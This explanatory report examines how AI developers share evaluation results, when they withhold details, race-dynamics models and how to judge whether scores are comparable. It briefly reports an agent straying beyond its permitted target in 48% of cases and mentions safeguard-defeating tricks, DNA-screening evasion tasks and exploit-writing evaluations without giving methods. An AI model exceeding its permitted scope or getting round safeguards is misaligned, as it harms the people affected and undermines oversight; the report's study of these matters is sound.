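# Sharing AI assessment details between competing firms, and the case for industry-wide assessment standards

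## What an AI assessment contains and who wants to see it

An AI assessment, or evaluation, is a structured test of an AI model. Some assessments measure what a model can do, such as finding security flaws in software or troubleshooting a laboratory experiment. Others measure how it tends to behave, such as whether it misleads users, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, run these tests before a release and publish some of the results in a model report, often called a system card, which also describes the model.

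Model reports can run to more than 200 pages, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does. But readers often cannot tell whether two companies' scores on the same test are comparable. Each company decides how to run the test and how much to publish about it, and keeps much of the rest from its competitors. The difficulty of comparing scores is the main argument for shared standards.

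### One test, from threat to decision

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are two forms of the same model. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. Before the release, Anthropic ran dozens of tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety.

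Anthropic chose the test to address the threat of people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, using a model to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and then deploying it with catastrophic results. It labels a model that could significantly help such people CB-1. Anthropic uses different tasks to test for CB-2, a separate label that covers novel weapons.

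Nobody can safely test the real scenario, so assessments use test items as a substitute. In VCT questions, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers another company's model, these questions leave out explicitly hazardous material. A high score is therefore good evidence of relevant knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a model could carry out an attack to completion. Tests with the same name can also contain different items. Beam's testers used only the 107 questions, out of 279, that have no images, while Anthropic ran a version with images.

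The next choice is which version of the model to test. Developers save copies, or snapshots, of a model during training, and they often keep a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The choice matters because a model that refuses to answer can look like one that does not know the answer. Anthropic found its CB-1 tests prone to this problem and took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, though its discussion of the VCT result does not specify which snapshot was used. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model from the summer of 2026, describes a starker case, in a task to design DNA sequences that evade the screening systems of companies that make DNA to order. The version without safeguards set a new high score, but the version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task. In another assessment, SecureBio found that two older models refused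 between 35% and 90% of the questions in certain sets, yet beat the newer model being tested on the questions they answered.

Testers must then draw out the model's best performance through their choice of prompts, tools, extra training and number of attempts, which is called elicitation. Anthropic had recently changed its VCT set-up so that newer models could use their "thinking" and "effort" settings, which govern how much a model reasons before it answers. The change lowered the score of one earlier model, Claude Opus 5, from 0.59 to 0.55 and raised that of another, Claude Mythos 5, from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic regards such shifts as too small to matter for CB-1, which is reasonable when every score is far above the threshold. But anyone using the test to rank the two models would have got the opposite order a few months earlier.

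Grading can matter more than elicitation. The VCT has an easier form, where the model picks one correct answer, and a harder one, where it must identify every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that when OpenAI used the easier form for its o3 model, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later gave both models the harder form, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored any agreed method.

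Readers also need a baseline to interpret a score. Human experts averaged 0.221 on the VCT, and Anthropic treats any score at or above that level as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, more than double the expert average. But o3 had already scored about double that average in 2025, so exceeding it no longer distinguishes one new model from another.

The score then informs a decision, always alongside other evidence. Anthropic weighed it with two longer virology tasks, a DNA-screening task like SecureBio's, and the judgement of specialists who had probed the model by hand. In its summary, the company states without qualification that the model has CB-1 capabilities. In the detailed chapter, it writes that it is hard to be fully confident and that it treats the model as CB-1 to be on the safe side. Either way, Anthropic put real-time filters on the public version and restricted access to the other.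 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows the same two-tier arrangement in November. Similarly, OpenAI classes the whole GPT-5.6 family as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* and matches its safeguards to that class.

### The details an assessment produces

By the end of this process, a developer has much more information than a score. The table lists it roughly in order, from what a company would publicize to what is most internal.

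| Kind of detail | In the virology example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion and headline score | Treated as CB-1; 0.58 on the VCT |
| Points of comparison | Expert average of 0.221, earlier models' scores, margins of error |
| Description of the test | Number of questions, answer format, who wrote them |
| Test conditions | Snapshot, safeguards on or off, tools, reasoning settings, number of attempts |
| Test material | The questions, the answer key, any grading instructions |
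| Raw transcripts | Everything the model wrote and did during the test |
| Facts about the model | Weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), training methods, unreleased versions, known holes in the safeguards |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns much of the upper part of this list into a checklist for model reports on chemical and biological tests. Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025 and found that the companies left out different things. For the VCT, Google gave margins of error but no expert score, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. None of the three gave a sample question from any test, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. Anthropic has since included both the expert score and the margins of error for the VCT in its 2026 report.

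### Who asks, and what for

Competitors have a safety reason to ask for assessment details. If one company discovers a trick that defeats its safeguards, others can check whether the trick works on their own models. When Anthropic published several such tricks, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that large AI developers fund to work on frontier safety and security, alerted researchers at other member companies, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Competitors can also learn from one another how to build a better test. They have a commercial reason too, since a detailed account of how a rival got the best out of its model may help them improve their own.

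Outside testers want access to the model more than documents about it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave SecureBio several snapshots, switched off the model's biological content filters and offered advice on elicitation. SecureBio needed all of this to measure what the model could do rather than what the public version's safeguards would allow. SecureBio's published principles present such independent testing as a way to give decision-makers more reliable information.

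Governments need the evidence to judge how much caution a model requires, and McCaslin and colleagues point out that governments can be too cautious or not cautious enough. Some governments now have legal grounds to ask for this evidence. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes that its compliance framework serves.

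Customers have narrower questions. A security company choosing a model wants to know how often the safeguards will block legitimate work, and Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters will still stop some harmless requests. The public, including the researchers and journalists who read assessments on its behalf, wants to know whether to believe a company that says its product is safe. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a company's own safety evidence earns trust only when outsiders can check it. They cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars, though they do not accuse AI developers of anything similar.

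### Four things a company can share

Every developer gains from seeing its competitors' assessment details but stands to lose by sharing its own, which may have commercial value or could help an attacker. A company that shares alone takes on this risk for its rivals' benefit. More disclosure also does little for outsiders if every company tests in its own way. For example, SecureBio reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the VCT without Codex, OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent, while Anthropic reports 0.58 for Mythos 5.1. Different organisations ran the two tests with different set-ups, so the four-point gap could come from the models, the set-ups or chance.

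A company may agree to some kinds of sharing and refuse others. The least demanding kind is sharing results, which means telling others what a test found. Sharing methods means giving others enough to repeat the test, including the questions, the grading rules and the techniques used to draw out the model's abilities. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, for example, gave the result of a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge but no sample question. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the report whether the test required recalling facts or reasoning and planning.

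A company can instead share access to the model and let others test it with their own methods. SecureBio accepted OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation but kept control of how it ran its tests. This arrangement lets the developer keep its own test questions private but exposes an unreleased model to outsiders.

Adopting a common standard is different again, because a company can do it without revealing anything about a particular model. A testing standard is a set of agreed rules for building and running a test, while a reporting standard covers what a company must disclose about any test and its results. STREAM is a reporting standard, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy it even when the tests it describes are badly flawed, provided that readers can see the flaws. Developers do back common standards. OpenAI says in *Helping build shared standards for advanced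 AI* that it helped found the Appia Foundation, a body within the Linux Foundation that will write open specifications for assessments. Supporting that work does not require OpenAI to show competitors any of its test questions.

### The promises of 2023

Much of the present effort goes back to July 2023, when the US government obtained voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The second of the eight commitments in the White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks* (2023) is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments". It covers trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. The companies promised to "establish or join a forum or mechanism" to develop and adopt shared standards and best practices. The wording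 on information sharing is looser, stating only that the forum "can facilitate" it. Eight more companies signed in September, and the revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), added that such sharing must respect privacy laws, regulations and contracts. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had announced the FMF in July. In the joint statement in Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to work on technical evaluations and support industry standards.

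PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* pointed out at the time that the voluntary commitments did not settle who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The companies averaged 53% across all eight commitments, and the six highest scorers were the six companies then in the FMF. The method counts only what companies disclose publicly, so a company that shared a great deal in private could still score badly on information sharing.

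The commitments also left companies to decide the hardest question, which is how much of an assessment to disclose. The commitments treat the weights of unreleased models as core intellectual property but do not mention test questions or elicitation. Public reports must include safety evaluations, but for dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company judges that for itself.

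## Deciding which assessment details to withhold

A company that decides for itself what to publish may withhold a detail because it is a trade secret, because it could help an attacker, or because publishing it would spoil the test or weaken the company's security. It may also withhold details because it fears lawsuits or bad press. Some of these reasons justify keeping a detail from competitors, and others justify keeping it from the public, but fear of lawsuits or bad press justifies neither.

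### The reasons for withholding

Trade secrets are mainly a reason to keep details from competitors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect their intellectual property, but low transparency makes their models harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study. Elicitation methods are probably the most valuable part of an assessment to a rival, because a prompt or set of tools that raises a model's score on a hacking test may also make the model better at ordinary programming.

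Scores from unreleased models are also valuable because they show how far ahead a company is. Companies do act on such hints. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) cites OpenAI's own account of starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. But a score loses most of its commercial value once the model is on sale, since any competitor can then buy access and run its own tests. The trade-secret argument is also weaker when the recipient is a government body or an outside tester that builds no models, although every extra recipient adds some risk of a leak.

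Information hazards, details whose publication could help someone cause harm, are mainly a reason to withhold information from the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "transparency-security trade-off" in which openness allows accountability and collaboration, while secrecy keeps knowledge from people who would misuse it. A headline score is rarely hazardous because it doesn't teach anyone virology, but a transcript can be, because a model that passes a biology test may have written out correct laboratory steps. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests redacting sensitive material that is not core to the result, or restricting who can read the riskiest reports.

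Sharing assessment details with a competing frontier developer is less worrying than making them public. The developer's own models can often produce similar material, and it already needs staff who can handle such material safely.

Test questions need protection from both the public and competitors. A model trained on the answers can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers train on text from the web, so published questions can end up in any company's training data, including that of the company that wrote them. A competitor that receives the questions privately could deliberately train on them or on close variants, and the test's owner would struggle to prove it.

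*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, mentions two technical aids. A canary is a unique string of characters that testers put in their files. Developers can remove any document containing it from their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the file. Canaries work only if developers look for them. A cryptographic commitment is a short code that testers compute from the questions and publish in advance. Anyone who later sees the questions can check that they match the code. This shows that the questions haven't changed, but not that they were good questions.

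A firm can also share some details of a test and still protect it. Publishing one or two sample questions barely weakens a test with hundreds of items, yet the reports that Reed and colleagues checked included none.

Companies have a good security reason not to tell competitors or the public exactly how they protect their model weights. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on the White House commitments, accept that fully disclosing these protections could undermine them. But 11 of their 16 companies scored zero on weight security, while at least one company met each individual criterion. Most companies could therefore reveal more without giving away their defences. Companies also need to keep unfixed holes in a model's safeguards out of public view, but competitors with similar models have a good reason to hear about them.

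Legal liability gives companies a motive to withhold assessment details, but outsiders have little reason to accept it as a justification. California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own safety framework, which is its policy for identifying and managing catastrophic risks. What counts as a violation is still unclear, so a cautious lawyer might well recommend vague wording. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but answer that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks should provide. The same answer applies to test results that a plaintiff might use to show that a company knew about a danger. Antitrust law is different because it can forbid some exchanges between competitors outright.

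Bad publicity is the weakest reason for withholding assessment details. A company that reports an alarming result may look reckless or boastful. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. As Ding recounts, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". But readers most need the unfavourable results, and favourable results are misleading when published alone. *Evaluation Cards* therefore includes questions about whether a company ran the test on earlier versions without reporting it, and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication. A company can answer both questions without revealing any hazardous detail.

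### Sorting the details of one assessment

Several reasons can apply to the same detail. For example, an assessment might have a model search widely used software for unknown security flaws and write exploits, which are programs that use the flaws to break in, as Mythos Preview's did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, regularly grades AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of such flaws, with some runs costing under $50. The table sorts eight details that an assessment like this would produce. The ratings are judgements, and a different test would change some of them.

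| Detail | Commercial cost | Misuse risk | Damage to the test | Widest safe audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion and score for a released model | Low | Low | None | The public |
| Test conditions: snapshot, safeguards on or off, number of attempts | Low | Low | None | The public |
| Score of a model still in training | High | Low | None | Government and outside testers, in confidence |
| Exact prompts and tools used for elicitation | High | Medium | Low | Government and outside testers, in confidence; a general description for the public |
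| Test tasks and answer key | Medium | Medium | High | Outside testers, in confidence; a few retired tasks for the public |
| Unpatched flaws that the model found | Low | High | Medium | The software's maintainers; the public once a fix is out |
| A trick that defeats the safeguards | Low | High | Low | Government and competitors with similar models; the public once a fix is out |
| Full transcripts, including working exploits | High | High | High | A few outside testers, on the developer's own systems |

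How soon competitors should receive an assessment detail depends on the detail. They should be among the first to hear about a trick that defeats safeguards, but among the last to see the exact elicitation prompts. A firm that ranked every detail on a single scale from "secret" to "public" would therefore share some details with the wrong people.

The right audience can also change with time, for example when a maintainer fixes a flaw. Ding notes that Anthropic's April announcement included summaries of benchmark results, while details of unpatched flaws went through coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a flaw before everyone else.

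For most restricted details, a company can offer a less revealing version to a wider audience. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* sets out levels of disclosure for outside evaluators. At the minimal level, a company only makes assertions about its internal tests, including any conflicting results and the elicitation techniques it used. At the comprehensive level, it shares full reports with methods and thresholds, and transcripts from red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Assertions are easy to share, but the reader has to trust the company. An attestation, in which an independent party reads the withheld material and reports its conclusions, can reduce the need for that trust.

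### Can knowing a rival's capabilities make a race more dangerous?

The table lists the score of an unreleased model as a commercial secret, but there is also a safety argument for keeping it from competitors. A company that learns a rival is close may cut its precautions to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this risk mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*.

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*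 is the enmity between teams. A rival's success is therefore as good as the team's own when *e* is 0 and as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. They do this under three conditions:

- **No information.** Teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They all choose the same safety level, *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that figure is 1 or more.
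- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a limit of 1, so stronger teams take more care. The danger comes from weak winners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weaker still.
- **Public information.** Every team knows every capability. The leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a limit of 1, so a close race is dangerous even between two strong teams.

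A close rival is especially dangerous under public information. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2 and has chosen safety of 0.5. The second team can overtake by choosing safety just below 0.3, which gives it almost a 30% chance of success. It prefers that to losing, which is worth nothing to it, so the leader has to cut its safety in response. The leader stops cutting only at 0.2, because the second team could then draw level only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. At that level of safety, the leader wins but the chance of disaster is 80%.

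Putting numbers into the formulas for two teams gives these overall chances of disaster:

| Enmity and maximum capability | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The first row matches the paper's best-known conclusion, that more information means more danger. The second row shows an exception that Armstrong and colleagues also point out. When enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking, public information can be safer than private information. Total ignorance is always at least as safe as either, but real developers can't avoid knowing what their own models can do. The practical choice is therefore between private and public information, and neither is always safer in the model.

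The model also makes strong assumptions: there is one race with one prize, only the winner's precautions matter, and the team with the highest score is certain to win. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes the last of these. In its version, a lead only raises the probability of winning, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how steeply that probability rises. Public information then leads competitors to take more precautions if they discover they are far apart, and fewer if they discover they are close. In the case the paper plots, with enmity of 0.9, public information increases the danger only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, a small lead adds too little to the chance of winning to be worth the risk.

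Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 revealed a narrow lead and pushed the United States into a space race. In the missile race, the United States wrongly believed that it was far behind and built up its forces. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have calmed that race. These cases show how the mechanism could work, but they don't test the model because they were chosen to illustrate it.

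It is unclear whether decisiveness is high or low in competition between AI companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new AI models are. But AI companies release models repeatedly, and a company that loses one round can still sell its next model. They also already know a lot about one another, because anyone can test a released model. The worry about racing therefore applies mainly to assessments of models that are still secret.

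*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, supports part of the theory. Players became more likely to choose unsafe development once a competitor had done so. Their general appetite for risk did not significantly predict their later unsafe choices once the analysis controlled for their position in the race and what had happened so far. If unsafe behaviour also spreads this way between companies, credible evidence that a competitor is being careful could be worth sharing.

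### Sharing safety results without sharing progress

*Racing to the Precipice* finds harm in sharing information about capability, and many safety results contain almost none. A grading error in a popular test, or a trick that defeats safeguards, reveals little about how soon a company will finish its next model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries as one way to build trust and lower enmity. Lower enmity reduces the danger under all three conditions. They add that secrecy can hinder that trust.

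Dangerous-capability results are the difficult case, because a finding that a model can break into computer networks is both a safety warning and news that somebody has built such a model. Ding analyses a case in which one laboratory has verifiable evidence of a hazard and decides whether to warn the public, and a rival then decides whether to speed up its own research. The confirmed hazard gives the rival a reason to hold back, because both companies would suffer in an accident. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests that the first laboratory is ahead, which gives the rival a reason to speed up.

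Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from a faster rival, so they withhold dangerous findings more often. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18% of advanced laboratories with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

Warnings can still make everyone safer. If a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of a shared accident, it will warn others only when the protection outweighs the harm from a faster race. Outside rewards, such as subsidies or favourable publicity, can lead it to warn even when the harm is greater. In the example, warnings lower the chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points without a reward and by 0.039 points with a moderate one, but raise it by 0.077 points with a very large one.

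A confidential channel helps much more. When Ding lets laboratories report privately to the people who can fix the problem, the share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%, and accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points instead of 0.024. These figures come from invented inputs, so they suggest the direction of any real effect but not its size.

The channel works because the rival never sees the report, so the result supports private warnings to governments and software maintainers but does not apply to a forum where the rival is a member. A company that warns competitors directly can still limit what it reveals by describing the hazard and the fix while leaving out the score, the model's name and the planned release date.

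### What companies disclose in practice

Companies are most open about what their products can do. Wang and colleagues broke the White House commitments down into 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each criterion and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

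The results on information sharing were much more mixed. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium that could be used for sharing, run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But only seven belonged to a forum that the researchers could credit with sharing information about risks. Nine showed public evidence of sharing information with other companies, and only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, with a government.

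Written promises about safety practices are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores partly reflect companies' failure to adopt practices already in use elsewhere. The criteria cover all of risk management, and disclosure is only one part of it.

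Stelling and colleagues gave lower marks to wording such as "may" than to firm commitments. xAI, which scored 16%, says in its framework that it "may redact" information from its publications. Redaction can be justified, but readers cannot tell from this wording alone whether a missing result was hazardous, commercially valuable or merely embarrassing. Even firm commitments do not guarantee publication, as Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model report despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results.

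The most recent grades for information sharing vary widely between companies. For its summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, from public documents and a survey that five of them answered. Members of a seven-person panel then graded the companies in their own areas of expertise, without fixed weights for individual indicators. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a B−, and Meta received a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each received a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral each received a D−.

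These grades measure general openness more than the sharing of assessment details. The ten indicators include whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model), how it engages with safety legislation and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The index's separate risk assessment grade is more relevant, because one of its six indicators covers how openly companies describe their elicitation methods. No company received more than a C+ for risk assessment, and four failed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a company is doing little or just disclosing little.

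## Judging whether two firms' results can be compared

Two results are comparable when a reader can attribute the difference between them to the models rather than to how the companies ran the test. A company can disclose a lot about its test and still publish a score that can't be fairly compared with a competitor's. The case for industry-wide standards rests on the claim that most published results aren't comparable and won't be until companies follow shared rules.

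### The argument for a common method

The argument starts with people who have to use scores to compare different developers' models, such as a customer choosing between two models or a government deciding which one needs a closer look. Some decisions don't require that comparison. To judge the risk from Mythos 5.1, Anthropic compared the model's score on the VCT, a virology test, with that of human experts, and didn't need to know how OpenAI tests its models.

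Strong evidence shows that a score depends on the test conditions as well as the model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 tied on the easier form of the VCT but were nine points apart on the harder one. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which presents a reporting format separate from *Evaluation Cards*, reviewed 68 papers and concluded that a report should give the benchmark, metric and prompting method for every score, because scores can vary significantly with the prompt.

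A gap between two scores is evidence about the models only if the test conditions were the same, or if somebody knows how much the difference in conditions affected the scores. If a tool adds ten points to any model's score, a reader who knows this can subtract them, but the same tool may add ten points to one model and forty to another, in which case no general correction exists.

The argument also depends on the factual claim that developers test in different ways and publish too little for readers to adjust for the differences. The public record mostly supports this, though the evidence is stronger for ordinary benchmarks than for safety tests.

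The argument's last step, from "results aren't comparable" to "companies need a shared standard", is its weakest. An outside organisation can run the same test on every company's models without the companies agreeing on anything. Its method then becomes a standard in practice, at least for that test, and companies that dislike the method will dispute it. This happened in 2026 with ARC-AGI-3.

### How a change of set-up reversed a ranking

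ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and plan its moves. The score reflects how many actions the model needs compared with members of the public who tried the same games. It tests general ability rather than safety, but is unusually useful here because one independent organisation, ARC Prize, ran the same models under two sets of conditions and published both results.

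The dispute began in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI blamed the harness, the software that passes a model the task, relays its actions and controls what it remembers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the two settings, which kept that reasoning between steps and had the model summarise old material to save space. ARC Prize replied that its official scores left out such provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

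By September, ARC Prize was running both kinds of test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also uses the memory features each model's developer designed for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

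November's leading models rank differently on the two harnesses. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on the Standard harness, with 81.2% according to Faisal and 79% according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the harness, but this is almost certainly an adapter score because it is so far above both Standard figures.

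| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 to 19 points |

Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about ten points on the Standard harness and trails it by two with the adapter. Comparing OpenAI's 100% with the adapter to Fable's 79% on the Standard harness would suggest a 21-point lead for OpenAI that exists under neither set of conditions. Readers can't correct for the harness by subtracting a fixed amount, because the adapter raised the score of Google's model by more than twice as much as that of Anthropic's (last column).

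Comparisons over time have the same problem. ARC Prize's results table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3, which lists a Standard score for GPT-5.6 (7.78%) and an adapter score for GPT-6 (99.95%). On the Standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose by 55 points between July and September, which is still a very large improvement but smaller than the 92-point gap in the table.

### A procedure for checking two results

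Before reading anything into the gap between two scores, a reader should be able to answer the following questions about both tests.

1. **Did the models face the same items?** A shared name is not enough. *Evaluation Cards* traces a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 "on MATH" to the advanced section of MATH-500, one of several tests in the MATH family. In the sample reports that Dhar and colleagues drew up, one small open model scores 32.5 on MATH and another scores 84.8 on MATH-500, so the two numbers shouldn't be ranked. Published items also differ from held-back ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, note that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games but 7.78% on the semi-private set.

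2. **Which version of each model took the test?** The answer should cover the snapshot and the reasoning effort. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The testers may not have tried every level. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time for only the High setting on ARC-AGI-3, so 30.2% may not be the best that model could do.

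3. **Were the safeguards on or off?** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares two models on a test of whether an agent strays beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time "without production safeguards", and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The sentence attaches that condition only to the older model. If the newer one had its safeguards on, some of the improvement may belong to the safeguards.

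4. **Which tools and harness did each model have?** Web search, a place to run code and memory between steps can all raise a score. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, and warns that the result describes the model and its tools together.

5. **How many attempts did each model get, and which one counted?** Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games by running Claude Opus 4.8 first, rerunning every game that scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and keeping the higher score. They state this rule openly. But a retry that can only help will raise any score, and a model that wins each game half the time would win three-quarters of them if it could replay every loss once.

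6. **Who or what graded the answers?** The grader may be a program, a person or another AI model. Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly. A strict grader that rejects a tenth of the correct answers and accepts a twentieth of the wrong ones will report 47.5%. A lenient one that accepts all the correct answers and a fifth of the wrong ones will report 60%.

7. **What was the scoring rule?** On the instruction-following test IFEval, the sample reports by Dhar and colleagues list one model's score as "Pass@1" and another's as "strict prompt accuracy". The treatment of unfinished work matters too. The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain that ARC Prize marks tasks as incorrect if a model doesn't complete them. If a model solves 60 tasks out of 100 and runs out of time on another 20, this rule gives 60%, but a company that left out the unfinished tasks would report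 75%.

8. **Were there enough items to separate the scores?** Even identical tests produce different scores by chance, and small tests do so often.

Two results can sometimes be compared despite a mismatch in test conditions, if it's clear which model the mismatch favored. If one model gets a single attempt and still beats a rival that had five, the result is more convincing because the rival had the advantage. If the higher scorer had the extra attempts, it's unclear which model is better. When one of the questions can't be answered from a report, the safe assumption is that the conditions differed.

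A dangerous-capability score from a weak set-up can also serve as a minimum estimate of what a model can do. A model that scores 60% with poor prompts can do at least that well with good ones, so a high score is informative even if no other firm tested under the same conditions, but a low score from the same set-up provides very little information.

### Working out the role of chance

Suppose two companies test their models on 100 items each, and the models score 40% and 55%. Both scores would shift a little with a different sample of similar items. The standard error of the gap measures how much it would typically shift:

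√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p* is a model's score and *n* is the number of items it was tested on. For these scores, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, so it runs from about 1 to 29 points. The second model is probably better, but its advantage could be trivial or very large. With 50 items each, the interval would run from about −4 to 34 points, and the first model might be the better one.

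Detecting small gaps requires much larger tests. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5.1 scored four points apart on the VCT. Even if both had answered about 300 questions, roughly the length of the full test, under identical conditions, the interval for the gap would run from about −4 to 12 points. Each model would have to answer roughly 1,200 questions before the interval for such a gap just excluded zero. Few expert-written tests of dangerous knowledge are nearly that long.

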